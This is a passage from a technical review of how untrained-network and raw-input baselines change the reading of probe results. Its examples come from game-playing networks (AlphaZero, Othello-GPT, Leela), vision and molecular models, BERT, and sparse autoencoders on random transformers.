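The small-board probes had an easier task, since they only had to decide which side was ahead, and one side was often well ahead. The opposite results for material in the two untrained networks may therefore come from differences in the positions and the form of the question rather than in the networks.

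McGrath and colleagues argue that because they fitted every probe in the same way, any change in score must reflect a change in AlphaZero's internal representations. This holds only if a change in the overall size of the activations counts as a change in representation, because the probes' regularization penalty lowers the score when activations are small. Cross-validation could not fully correct for this, since the weakest penalty available for numerical concepts was 0.003. The scores at step zero may therefore understate what was decodable.

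In the trained network, probe scores for mate threats rise from layer to layer. McGrath and colleagues take this rise, together with related results, as evidence that the network has learned to look at least one move ahead. But the difference in material also becomes easier to decode with depth, so a probe that used it as a cue for mate could improve in the same way without any look-ahead.

### Othello-GPT: reconstructing a board from moves

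Chess networks like AlphaZero receive the board as input, so the contents of a square are trivially decodable. They are much harder to work out if a network receives only a list of moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained such a network, Othello-GPT, to continue games of Othello with legal moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move flips any unbroken line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the same colour. A filled square stays filled, but its colour can change many times.

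Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer with a 512-dimensional residual stream. Its top prediction was illegal 93.29 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent of the time after training on 20 million random games. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Depending on the layer, the probes misclassified 20.4 to 23.1 per cent of squares in the trained network and 26.7 to 28.9 per cent in an untrained one. They concluded that if the network represents the board, the representation "does not have a simple linear form".

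An error of 27 per cent is much better than the 47 per cent from always answering "empty". A probe can do this well on a random transformer because nearly uniform attention gives the latest move an average of the vectors for all the moves so far. The random vectors for the 60 possible moves are linearly independent in 512 dimensions, so a probe can recover which squares players have used. But averaging loses most of the information about the order of the moves, and therefore about who made each one.

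Identifying every filled square correctly but guessing its colour at random would give an error of 23.5 per cent, since 47 per cent of squares are filled. The untrained network's error is within a few points of this and rises by only about 0.3 points per layer, as we would expect if skip connections carry the information upwards while each random layer dilutes it slightly. The trained network's best layer is only about three points better than the 23.5 per cent baseline.

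Nonlinear probes gave a very different result. Li and colleagues used small probes with one hidden layer, and the error in the trained Othello-GPT fell to 1.7 per cent at the seventh layer. In the untrained network it stayed between 25.4 and 26.4 per cent. A third network, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, had a lowest error of 9.4 per cent. The untrained baseline is especially useful here because a more powerful probe might have computed the board state itself. If it could do that from the moves alone, it should have done better on the untrained network too.

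### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes can decode the board if the labels are changed. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes on the same trained network reached 90.9 per cent accuracy at the earliest layer listed and 99.6 per cent at the best one. With black and white as labels, their linear probes never exceeded 75 per cent.

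The two labellings are related by XOR. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. A disc is "mine" when m = c × t equals +1. Because t × t = 1, the colour is c = m × t. If a network encodes m and t in separate directions, a linear probe can decode either one but cannot multiply them to get the colour. It has to guess the colour, which gives an error near 23.5 per cent, close to what Li and colleagues measured.

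The small gap between the trained and untrained networks was therefore real, but it held only when the probes labelled pieces by colour. Training made "mine" much more linearly decodable but did little for "black". A missing gap can mislead as much as a high score reported without a baseline. AlphaZero's probes avoid this problem because the network's input always shows the board from the side of the player to move.

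Nanda and colleagues also report an accuracy of 33.9 to 37.0 per cent for a linear probe on a randomly initialised network. This is too low to serve as a baseline and would exaggerate the benefit of training. It is close to the accuracy of choosing among three labels at random. Always answering "empty" would do better, and choosing the most common state for each square at each point in the game scores 61.8 per cent in their own comparison. The untrained network of Li and colleagues corresponds to an accuracy of 71 to 73 per cent. Nanda and colleagues do not state which labels they used for the random network, but relabelling the colours could hardly explain the difference, because it leaves the empty squares unchanged.

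One possible cause is that the probe had not finished learning, perhaps because the untrained activations were much smaller than the trained ones. A well-fitted probe on an untrained network would probably score near 72 per cent for "mine" and "yours" as well, since neither labelling should be easier to decode from random layers. On that estimate, training added about 27 points at the best layer, less than half the gain calculated from the published figures but still a large effect.

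Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how well a linear classifier could predict the board from a description of the moves played. For each square, the description recorded whether anyone had played there, whether that player was the one about to move, and how many moves ago it happened. This describes the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. The classifier was right for 76 per cent of squares with black and white as labels, and for 80 per cent with "mine" and "theirs". Linear probes on the trained Othello-GPT scored 74.5 and 98.6 per cent, respectively.

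The black-and-white probe did slightly worse than a classifier that ignores flipping, while the relative probe did almost 19 points better than that classifier. The second result is strong evidence that the trained network tracks flips. Garg's description is a stricter baseline than the raw list of moves because it links each move to the player who made it. Garg fitted the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square and therefore treats their scores as lower bounds.

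Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses this information by shifting its activations along the probe's directions to change the colour of a disc. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone, so the probe's directions evidently affect which moves the network predicts.

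A network need not use a decodable board to choose its moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a version of Othello-GPT with one layer and one attention head that plays legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. Linear probes for the relative board work about as well on it as on the first layer of deeper versions, but its choice of moves does not depend on the information they find, whereas the choice of moves in a four-layer version does.

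### Chess from a list of moves

Chess-GPT, the corresponding network for chess, is a language model that Adam Karvonen trained on written game records. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) notes that Karvonen, like Nanda and colleagues, labelled pieces relative to the side to move. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) summarises a later study in which Karvonen and colleagues compared linear probes with sparse dictionaries. These dictionaries express activations as sums of a few directions from a large set learned without labels.

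Karvonen and colleagues selected dictionary features that indicated a certain piece on a certain square with a precision of at least 0.95, then used them to reconstruct the board in new games. The best dictionaries scored 0.85 on the trained network, and dictionaries from a randomly initialised one scored 0.01. On a second measure, how well the features cover the board's properties, the scores were 0.48 and 0.11. Linear probes on the trained network scored 0.98 on both measures.

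The 0.01 comes from a dictionary and the 0.98 from a probe, so the 0.01 can't serve as an untrained baseline for the 0.98. A dictionary is learned without labels and can find a property only if it stands out in the activations. A probe is trained on labels and can combine hundreds of faint signals, as it does in the untrained Othello network. The dictionary result is good evidence that training makes board properties stand out, but a linear probe on the random network could well score far above 0.01.

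In chess, a predictor can also raise its score by assuming that pieces have not moved. When pieces on their starting squares were included, dictionaries scored 0.52 at the first layer, where probes find little information about the board. A sensible baseline for a network that receives moves would therefore include a predictor given only the starting position and the number of moves played.

### Looking ahead in Leela

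Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine similar to AlphaZero. Its neural network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It processes the 64 squares of the board as a language model processes 64 words. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the network takes future moves into account when it evaluates a single position without a search program.

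"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solves and a weaker version does not. It trained a probe on the activations for the starting position to predict the third move of the solution, which is the player's second move. The probe was right 92 per cent of the time. It was bilinear, meaning that it forms weighted sums of products of two activations. Such a probe can compute XOR by itself, so a high score is weaker evidence about the activations than the same score from a linear probe would be.

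Jenner and colleagues plotted the same probe's accuracy on the trained model and on a random one. In this architecture, the random model is also nearly an input baseline, because its skip connections carry each square's contents upwards at that square and give the probe a slightly blurred copy of the board. The probe's accuracy on the random model therefore shows roughly how well a bilinear probe can guess the third move from the position alone, using regularities such as a tendency for moves to land near the enemy king.

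In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. A probe that can find the square of the first move can therefore predict the square of the second quite well by repeating it. A random-model baseline on the same puzzles controls for shortcuts that are visible on the board, but not for those that depend on knowing the best first move, which is available only from the trained network.

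Jenner and colleagues also tested for look-ahead without probes, by replacing the activations at one square with those from a slightly altered position and measuring how much less likely the correct first move became. Replacing the activations at the third move's destination in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The average reduction for the most influential unrelated square was 0.55. This is evidence that the network uses the information stored at the third move's destination, and it makes the case for learned look-ahead much more convincing than the probe could on its own.

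Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves. The probes became less accurate the further ahead the move was. Cruz calls the accuracy for the seventh move "considerably low, but still non-negligible" compared with a random model. Since the probe is usually wrong about that move, the claim about it depends entirely on the untrained baseline.

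Such a small margin also needs a careful uncertainty estimate. Cruz had 2,200 seven-move puzzles and grouped them by the pattern of squares involved. If a test group contained 200 puzzles, an accuracy of 10 per cent would have a standard error of about two percentage points. The random model's score varies with the draw of its weights, so several random models would make a better baseline than one. Cruz found further support in experiments that replaced activations, although the seventh move seemed to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

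### Pins

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* has perhaps the most complete set of baselines for one chess concept, the absolute pin, in which moving a piece would expose its own king to attack. The network is a transformer with 270 million weights that Ruoss and colleagues built to play chess without search. The linear probe scored well above all three baselines, which repeated the task on a plain encoding of the board, on an untrained model, and with random labels.

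Together, these comparisons rule out the main explanations other than learning. A pin is also hard to decode from random features, because a rook on e8 pins a piece to a king on e1 only if that piece is the king's colour and is the only piece on the six squares between them.

A simpler cue could still account for part of the score. Every pin requires a king in line with an enemy rook, bishop or queen, and a trained network might make that alignment decodable without identifying pins. One way to check is to include many positions with this alignment but two pieces in between, so that neither is pinned.

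The study used alignment as a control when it tested whether the network relies on pins. Shifting the activations along the pin direction changed the network's evaluation of positions, but an equally large shift along the alignment direction changed it more, even though the two directions were almost perpendicular. The recommended move rarely changed in either case. The layers where the probe did best were not the layers where shifts had the most effect, both in this network and in a version with 9 million weights. The evidence that training made pins decodable is therefore stronger than the evidence that the network uses them to choose moves.

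### The scores side by side

In the table of main results, "plotted" marks a score shown in a graph, and a dash marks a cell without a number. The Othello input scores come from Garg's linear classifier. The other Othello scores come from Li and colleagues for black and white, and from Nanda and colleagues for "mine" and "yours".

| Model | Input | Concept | Trained | Untrained | Input score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
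| 4-by-5 chess agent | Board | Material advantage | Plotted | Plotted | – |
| 6-by-6 chess agent | Board | Material advantage, mate threat | Plotted | Plotted, already detectable | – |
| AlphaZero | Last eight positions | Each side's piece count | High | High | High |
| AlphaZero | Last eight positions | Material difference | Plotted, rises with depth | Low | Low |
| AlphaZero | Last eight positions | Stockfish evaluation | R² above 0.75 | Very low | Plotted |
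| Othello-GPT | Moves | Black, white or empty | 76.9–79.6% | 71.1–73.3% | 76% |
| Othello-GPT | Moves | Mine, yours or empty | 90.9–99.6% | 33.9–37.0%, doubtful | 80% |
| Chess-GPT | Moves | Piece on each square | 0.98 | – | – |
| Leela | Board | Third move | 92% (bilinear) | Plotted | – |
| Leela | Board | Seventh move | Plotted | Plotted | – |
| Searchless chess transformer | Position as text | Absolute pin | Well above baselines | Lower, no figure | Lower, no figure |

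The percentages are not comparable across rows because the accuracy of guessing differs. Picking one of 64 squares at random identifies a future move's destination 1.6 per cent of the time, whereas always answering "empty" is correct for about half of the squares in Othello.

The input format affects what is decodable before training as much as the architecture does. All of these transformers have skip connections, but the connections carry moves in Othello-GPT and a board position in Leela. A linear probe should therefore be able to recover the piece on every square almost perfectly from an untrained Leela, while it can recover little more than which squares are occupied from an untrained Othello-GPT of any width. Claims about whether board state is decodable from a random network can't be interpreted without knowing the network's input.

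## Untrained baselines in vision, molecular and language models

Vision models receive pixels, molecular models atoms and bonds, and language models words. As with the game-playing networks, what a linear probe can decode from an untrained model depends on how directly the input describes the concept. It also depends on how researchers fit the probe, most clearly in the vision model DINOv3.

### Object positions in rendered scenes

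DINOv3-B/16 is a transformer trained on unlabelled images. It cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and processes them much as a language model processes words. To test it, Kutluozen and colleagues created SVG-World, a collection of computer-drawn scenes with known object positions. Each scene contains four people and two animals, each with a horizontal position and a depth, so there are 12 positions to decode. The collection has 10,000 layouts, each drawn in both an underwater and a western style. Kutluozen and colleagues fitted the probes on half of the scenes, using 768 activations that summarise the whole image.

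As described earlier, replacing a fixed ridge penalty with a cross-validated one doubled the untrained network's mean forward R² from 0.33 to 0.66, but raised the pretrained network's only from 0.88 to 0.91. The gap between them fell from 0.55 to 0.25, so the fixed penalty accounted for more than half of the original gap.

Kutluozen and colleagues first set the penalty on squared weights to 1 for both networks, but the untrained network's activations had 14 to 29 times less variance. If activations shrink by a factor of c, the weights must grow by the same factor to give the same predictions, which increases the penalty term by a factor of c². A penalty of 1 on the untrained network was therefore as strong as a penalty of 14 to 29 on the trained one.

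Under the earlier formula for a single isolated signal, a probe trained on 5,000 examples with a penalty of 1 reaches an R² of 0.97 if a position accounts for a variance of 0.001 in the trained activations. If the same signal has one-twentieth of that variance in the untrained network, R² drops to 0.36.

### Why small objects show the largest gap

The mean scores hide large differences between the figures. With the fixed penalty, the results were:

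| Position | Pretrained R² | Untrained R² |
|---|---|---|
| People, mean of 8 positions | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Animals, mean of 4 positions | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| First person, depth | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Turtle, horizontal | 0.76 | 0.03 |

The animals are smaller than the people, and Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretraining contributes most for small foreground objects. They report that the gap for animals remains when they choose the penalty by cross-validation.

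The effect of size follows from how a position appears in the pixels. Take an object of fixed shape and colour on a plain background, and add up all the pixel values, each multiplied by its horizontal coordinate x:

Σ x × (pixel value) = a × (object's position) + constant.

The position is therefore a linear concept, like material balance in chess. The factor a is the object's area multiplied by its contrast with the background. An animal with half the area of a person changes this sum half as much when it moves and contributes a quarter as much variance. Training can amplify the animal's signal, but random weights amplify its pixels no more than any others, so the signal is easily lost among those from larger figures.

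An earlier test set by the same team supports this explanation, because it compares large and small features within one image. Each picture shows a smiley face with 15 adjustable properties. The untrained DINOv3 matched the pretrained one on the position and size of the face and the colour of its skin, with R² above 0.85. For the shape and placement of the eyes and mouth, and for eye colour, the untrained network's R² was at most 0.23 and mostly near zero, while the pretrained network's was between 0.67 and 0.99. The pretrained network's advantage on these small features grew gradually from layer to layer.

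When Kutluozen and colleagues put two faces in each picture, R² stayed below about 0.45 for every property, even in the pretrained network. They labelled the faces from left to right, so a property such as "the left face's mouth width" depends on comparing the two positions as well as on the mouth itself. This makes it far harder to express as a weighted sum.

### Pixels as a baseline

Kutluozen and colleagues also fitted probes directly to the images, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They ran the same comparison on three standard datasets of images with known properties: 3D Shapes (an object in a coloured room), MPI3D (realistic renderings of an object on a robot arm) and dSprites (flat white shapes on black).

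| Images | Pretrained DINOv3 | Untrained DINOv3 | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.995 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.998 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| dSprites | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

The two networks tie on 3D Shapes, where the properties include the colours of the floor, wall and object. These colours fill much of the image, so a random network almost inevitably preserves them. The pixel score of 0.998 confirms that the properties were almost perfectly linearly decodable from the input.

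On SVG-World, pretraining made positions more decodable from DINOv3 than from an untrained copy, but less decodable than from the pixels. The untrained network loses some position information when it compresses the image into 768 numbers, and training reduces that loss. The pretrained network beats both baselines only on MPI3D. That result is better evidence that its layers made something newly accessible. The pixel probe had 3,072 inputs, though, four times as many as the probes on DINOv3.

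Untrained networks appear to score higher when they have more activations. On SVG-World, untrained DINOv3 models with 384, 768 and 1,024 activations scored 0.45, 0.66 and 0.74, while the pretrained versions stayed between 0.86 and 0.91. This agrees with the theory that width helps random networks most. But width is only part of the explanation, because the larger models also differ in other ways, and three other untrained transformers with 768 activations scored between 0.45 and 0.58.

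ResNet-50, the widest network in the comparison, has 2,048 activations at its output. Its untrained copy scored 0.95 and the pretrained network 0.93. A figure's location can still affect these activations even though ResNet-50 averages over all image locations just before the probe, because its convolutional layers first mix each figure with the scenery behind it and with the zeros that pad the image's edges. Kutluozen and colleagues left this network out of their overall counts because its normalisation layers still had their starting values.

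On photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, pretrained DINOv3 reached a mean R² of 0.39 and the untrained network 0.07. These probes used the fixed penalty, so the gap may again be overestimated. On SVG-World, reverse R² and transfer between the two drawing styles distinguish pretrained DINOv3 from its untrained copy more sharply than these forward scores do.

### Earlier probes of random image networks

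Probes of untrained networks can make very large errors, as an earlier comparison shows. Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019), in *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, trained the image classifier InceptionV3 on 5,640 pictures of textures and probed an early layer for colour and texture. On 376 held-out images, the probe for the proportion of cyan pixels had a mean squared error of 0.07 with the trained network and 200,000 with a random one.

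The error of 200,000 must have come from enormous regression weights that failed on new images, so it cannot show that the random network had lost the colour information. A proportion lies between 0 and 1, so a probe that always predicted the average would have an error of at most about 0.25. With stronger regularisation or better scaling, the probe on the random network would have done at least that well, and it might have done much better.

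Graziani and colleagues also trained a third network on randomly shuffled labels, which provides a more informative comparison. The shuffled labels carried no meaningful information about textures, yet this network's error for cyan was 0.032, lower than the properly trained network's. Its error for the proportion of orange pixels was higher, at 0.29 against 0.21 for the properly trained network. Much of the apparent learning about colour may therefore come from training of any kind, perhaps because training changes the scale of the activations.

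### Which decodable features training keeps

The features that are decodable before training can also predict what a network will learn. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made images of single objects that varied independently in shape, texture and colour. They probed untrained versions of AlexNet, which has no skip connections, and ResNet-50, which does. In both networks, colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Colour was perfectly decodable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

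Accuracy fell through AlexNet's later, fully connected layers, as the theory of random projections predicts. The last convolutional layer has 9,216 activations, and Hermann and Lampinen narrowed the next two layers to 29 units each. They leave the effect of this width as a question for later work.

Skip connections did not give ResNet-50 an advantage. In a second set of images, a large letter was made of many small copies of another letter. Probes on untrained AlexNet identified both letters with more than 60 per cent accuracy, compared with about 25 per cent for untrained ResNet-50 and 4.3 per cent for guessing. ResNet-50 is much deeper, and its skip connections pass through random weights wherever the resolution changes, so more of the input may have been lost by the top layers.

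Hermann and Lampinen then trained the networks to recognise one feature and probed for all the features. The feature needed for the task became easier to decode, unless decoding accuracy was already at the maximum. The other features became harder to decode than in the untrained network, although accuracy remained above chance. A network that has learned its task well can therefore score below the untrained baseline on some features.

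One experiment used images in which colour and shape always went together, so a network could classify the objects equally well by either. After training, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet, while shape was less decodable in two of its layers than before training. When shape and texture went together instead, shape was more decodable after training. In both architectures, the feature that was more decodable after training had also been easier to decode from the untrained network.

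With only three features and two pairs, this is limited evidence for a general rule. The order could also have a common cause, such as colour affecting so many pixels that it is easy for both a probe and gradient descent. But Hermann and Lampinen found a related preference in non-image data, where one feature was linear in 32 binary inputs and another required XOR. In some cases, the easy feature suppressed the harder one even though the latter predicted the label more reliably.

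### Molecules and their atoms

In the molecular study mentioned at the start, *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, training made almost no difference to what linear probes could decode. The study compares a trained SynFlowNet with a randomly initialized network of the same design, a graph transformer with four layers and 2.9 million weights. SynFlowNet builds molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and known chemical reactions. Its training rewarded drug-likeness, a score between 0 and 1 that combines several simple chemical properties.

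The study ran the trained and untrained networks on the same 32,054 molecules and fitted linear probes to 256 activations per molecule. For drug-likeness, the probes reached an R² of 0.581 on the untrained network and 0.586 on the trained one. The untrained network's score varied by about 0.016 between random splits of the data, about three times the difference between the two networks. Among the 11 properties, training improved R² most for flexibility, by 0.036. The untrained network did slightly better for molecular weight.

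The input explains most of this. SynFlowNet receives a molecule as a graph of atoms connected by bonds, with features such as the chemical element attached to each atom. Molecular weight is a weighted sum of atom counts, much as material balance in chess is a weighted sum of piece counts. Whether a molecule contains a halogen depends only on whether it has a fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine atom. The network combines the vectors of all the atoms into one, and even random weights can preserve these counts well enough for a probe. On the trained network, the probe for size reached an R² of 0.996, and the probe for halogens made almost no ranking errors.

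A probe that used no network predicted drug-likeness with an R² of 0.612, slightly above both networks. Its inputs were simple counts, such as the numbers of atoms and rings, and a chemical fingerprint that records which small groups of atoms occur. Drug-likeness is an exact but nonlinear function of chemical properties that standard software can compute. The nonlinearity limits any linear probe and helps explain why all three scores are close to 0.6.

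The ranking changed when the test molecules had core structures absent from the training examples. The fingerprint probe's score for drug-likeness fell to 0.568, while the trained network's score barely changed. The study warns against treating this as evidence of learned chemistry, because the untrained network matched the trained one on ordinary test molecules. The study did not test the untrained network on molecules with new core structures, so the question remains open.

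The study also tested only one untrained network, so the variation of 0.016 comes from dividing the molecules differently, not from different random weights. Testing a few more sets of random weights would show how typical the result is, although the small gaps make it unlikely that training contributed much. The study also used more powerful, nonlinear probes to detect about 40 chemical groups, but it had no untrained baseline for them, so those high scores are little evidence of what training contributed.

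Training changed SynFlowNet, because only the trained version generates molecules with high rewards. These 11 properties do not measure that change because each can be computed directly from the input molecule, whereas SynFlowNet's task is to choose what to add next.

### Words and positions in an untrained transformer

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model has a table with one vector for each token. In BERT and similar transformers, it also has a table with one vector for each position in the text. The residual stream at position i starts as the sum

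x(0) = E[token] + P[i],

where E and P are the two tables. Before training, both contain random numbers, and the skip connections carry their sum upwards.

Random vectors are enough to identify the token, even though they have no meaning. Suppose each vector has 768 independent entries with a variance of 1. A linear classifier can take the dot product of x(0) with every vector in the token table. The correct token scores about 768. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the best score among the wrong ones is typically about 180, so the classifier identifies the token almost without error.

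The same method identifies a token's position. Predicting the position's number with a linear regression is harder, because the random vectors for neighbouring positions are no more alike than those for distant ones. With 512 positions, position vectors as large as the token vectors and all tokens equally common, the best R² at the input is about 0.5. As with material difference in AlphaZero, the result depends on how the question is posed.

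Some transformers, such as the Pythia language models, rotate attention's query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, instead of adding position vectors. The residual stream then starts with the token alone, and any information about position has to come from the attention layers.

A probe can seem to show that a network represents grammar when the activations only identify the word. Many English words, such as "the" and "Napoleon", nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify them can learn their tags from its training labels. By Cover's count, a linear probe on 768 activations can fit arbitrary yes-or-no labels for about 1,500 random word vectors. A relatively small number of common words makes up most of any text, so a probe that has memorised their tags will score well.

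### From word identity to parts of speech

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained probes on LSTMs, networks that process a sentence word by word and carry activations forward from each word to the next. The probes had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, so they were not linear. For parts of speech, probes on an untrained LSTM were only 3 percentage points less accurate than probes on the best language model. For a finer set of 1,327 grammatical categories, the gap was 8 points.

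Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorising combinations of neighbouring words. An LSTM with random weights mixes each word into the activations it carries forward, so those activations contain information about the surrounding words. When they trained probes to name a neighbouring word, probes on the untrained network did better than those on any trained one. Training had evidently replaced some of this detail with other information.

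When the probe was trained on only 1 per cent of the labelled sentences, it had far fewer opportunities to memorise words and their tags. For the finer categories, the best language model's score fell by 9 points. The untrained network fell below every trained model and below the rule of giving each word its most common tag, which scored 62.3 per cent. Training the probe on all the labelled sentences had therefore hidden much of the difference between the networks.

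In 2019, Tenney and colleagues extended this kind of test to a range of grammatical and semantic tasks, under the name edge probing, and also used random encoders as baselines. Later work often found only small gaps between trained and random encoders. In 2020, for example, Voita and Titov compared the two on seven such datasets and found no clear advantage for the trained encoder on four of them.

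Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, traced many of the small gaps between trained and untrained models to repeated examples. They examined 17 datasets and found that most of the words in the part-of-speech tests also occurred in the training data. By their count, looking up a word's label in the training data would solve 90 per cent of the test cases in one collection of web text and 97 per cent in the Penn Treebank, which contains newspaper text.

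Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed the cases that lookup could solve and compared BERT with a copy that had random weights. On the remaining web text, linear probes for parts of speech scored 79.7 per cent on trained BERT and 25.9 per cent on the random copy. The drops in score they report imply that the probes scored about 94 and 63 per cent on the full test set, so the gap for linear probes was already large before any cases were removed.

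More powerful probes scored much higher on the random network. On the full Penn Treebank test, the same calculation gives about 66 per cent for a linear probe on random BERT and 83 per cent for a probe with a hidden layer, while both probes score about 97 per cent on trained BERT. We would expect this if the random network supplied only word identity and the larger probe could memorise more words. It also helps explain why Zhang and Bowman found such a small gap with nonlinear probes.

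The filtered test is also hard for a random network because many of the remaining words never appeared in the probe's training data. A new word's random vector is unrelated to those of similar words, so the probe has nothing to generalise from. In a trained model, nouns tend to have vectors that resemble those of other nouns. A large gap between trained and random networks may therefore come partly from the token embedding table, and need not mean that the upper layers extract grammatical information from context. Testing a random network with only the trained embedding table added would help separate these two effects.

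On a few tasks, the gap between trained and random BERT was small because both scored poorly with a linear probe. In one task, the probe received the average of two words' vectors and had to decide whether the words had a direct grammatical link. On the filtered Penn Treebank, a linear probe scored 64.5 per cent for trained BERT and 63.1 per cent for the random copy. A linear probe can add up evidence from each word in an average, but it can't use information about how the words combine. Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised the scores to 86.7 and 80.1 per cent. On a difficult test of pronouns, a linear probe scored about 50 per cent for both networks, roughly what guessing would achieve.

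### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The survival of word identity can also make the results of methods that use no labels misleading. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a dictionary of directions like those used on Chess-GPT. Researchers hope each direction, called a latent, corresponds to a concept the model has learned. There are too many latents to inspect by hand, so researchers have another language model describe when each one is active, then measure how well the description predicts its activity on new text.

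Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this method to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Their autoencoders had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. They scored the descriptions of 100 latents from each autoencoder. They compared trained models with models at their original random weights, and with models whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

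In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. In the smallest, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. Heap and colleagues also ran the trained model with each token's vector replaced by fresh random noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The high scores therefore depended on each token having a consistent vector, but did not require trained weights.

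To see what the latents represented, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. Latents in the random models usually responded to one or a few tokens, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range in later layers. A description such as "the word 'bank'" can accurately describe a latent in a random model, and so score highly, without revealing anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues accept that trained models contain more abstract features, and object only to treating the average score as evidence of them.

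The number of latents in each autoencoder may help explain why model size mattered. Pythia's vocabulary contains about 50,000 tokens. The smallest model has 512 activations in its residual stream, and its autoencoder had 32,768 latents, too few for every token to have its own. The largest model has 4,096 activations, and its autoencoder had 262,144 latents, about five per token.

Heap and colleagues leave the cause open. Random layers may preserve the sparse structure of language, in which only a few of many possible words occur at a time. The layers may also create some of this structure. In small simulations, a random network's outputs were easier to express with a few directions than its inputs were, even when the inputs were noise.

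In chess, dictionaries did separate the trained model from the random one, but Karvonen and colleagues had decided in advance which board properties the latents had to represent. A random model can score well much more easily when the descriptions are automated, because they can fit any pattern, however trivial. This problem also casts doubt on the clearest latents in the molecular study, which detect individual halogens. Chemical elements are part of the input, so an autoencoder trained on the untrained network might well contain similar detectors, but the study did not train one.

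### Where the gaps are large

The main comparisons, with cross-validated penalties for the image results, are:

| Concept | Trained | Untrained | Without a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and layout, 3D Shapes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.998 |
| Drug-likeness | 0.586 | 0.581 | 0.612 |
| Object positions, SVG-World | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.995 |
| Object properties, MPI3D | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Part of speech, web text after filtering | 79.7% | 25.9% | – |
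| Relation between two nouns | 55.1% | 22.4% | – |
| Grammatical link between two words | 64.5% | 63.1% | – |

The gap between trained and untrained networks is smallest for concepts that a probe can obtain by adding up large or numerous parts of the input, such as the colour of a wall, the weight of a molecule or the identity of a word. Random networks preserve these concepts well, and the molecular and image results suggest that a probe on a trained network may do no better than one on the raw input.

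Trained networks score much higher than untrained ones on two kinds of concept. Some are simple but faint, such as the position of a turtle or the width of a mouth, and random weights do not strengthen them. Others depend on relations or on similarities that the input does not describe. For example, when the concept was the relation between two nouns, lookup could solve only about 3 per cent of the test cases, and trained BERT scored more than twice as high as a copy with random weights.

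A small gap between the trained and untrained networks' scores can also mean that the probe can't decode the concept from either network, as with the grammatical link. Reporting the chance-level score beside the two scores would distinguish this from a case where both networks do well. Training also made some concepts harder to decode. This happened with neighbouring words, with features that a task doesn't need, and with 3D Shapes in ResNet-50, where the untrained network scored 0.99 and the trained one 0.88.

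## What a probing result can still show about learning

Suppose a linear probe for a yes-or-no concept is right 90 per cent of the time on a trained network, 85 per cent on untrained copies of it and 70 per cent on the raw input. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but many published results look similar. The researcher has to work out which explanations are ruled out by the untrained-network baseline and which by the raw-input baseline.

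### What each control rules out

The input baseline checks whether the concept was already linear in the input, in which case the network could have just passed it on. In the invented example, linearity in the input explains 70 per cent accuracy but not the other 20 points.

The untrained baseline tests whether random weights could account for those 20 points. The untrained copies must have the same architecture as the trained network, and the researcher should tune the probe's penalty separately for the input, the untrained copies and the trained network. The researcher should also test several draws of the random weights. If five untrained networks scored 82, 84, 85, 86 and 88 per cent, a researcher who tested only one of them could report a gap anywhere from 2 to 8 points.

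Labels chosen by a coin toss for each example are useful only for checking that the experiment is set up correctly. A probe score well above 50 per cent would point to a fault, such as the same positions appearing with the same labels in both the training and test sets.

Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed for language models in 2019, give each word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. They are more demanding because a probe that has memorised the tags will also do well on new sentences. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real concept minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scored 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on random tags would have a selectivity of only 5 points, and memorisation could explain most of its success.

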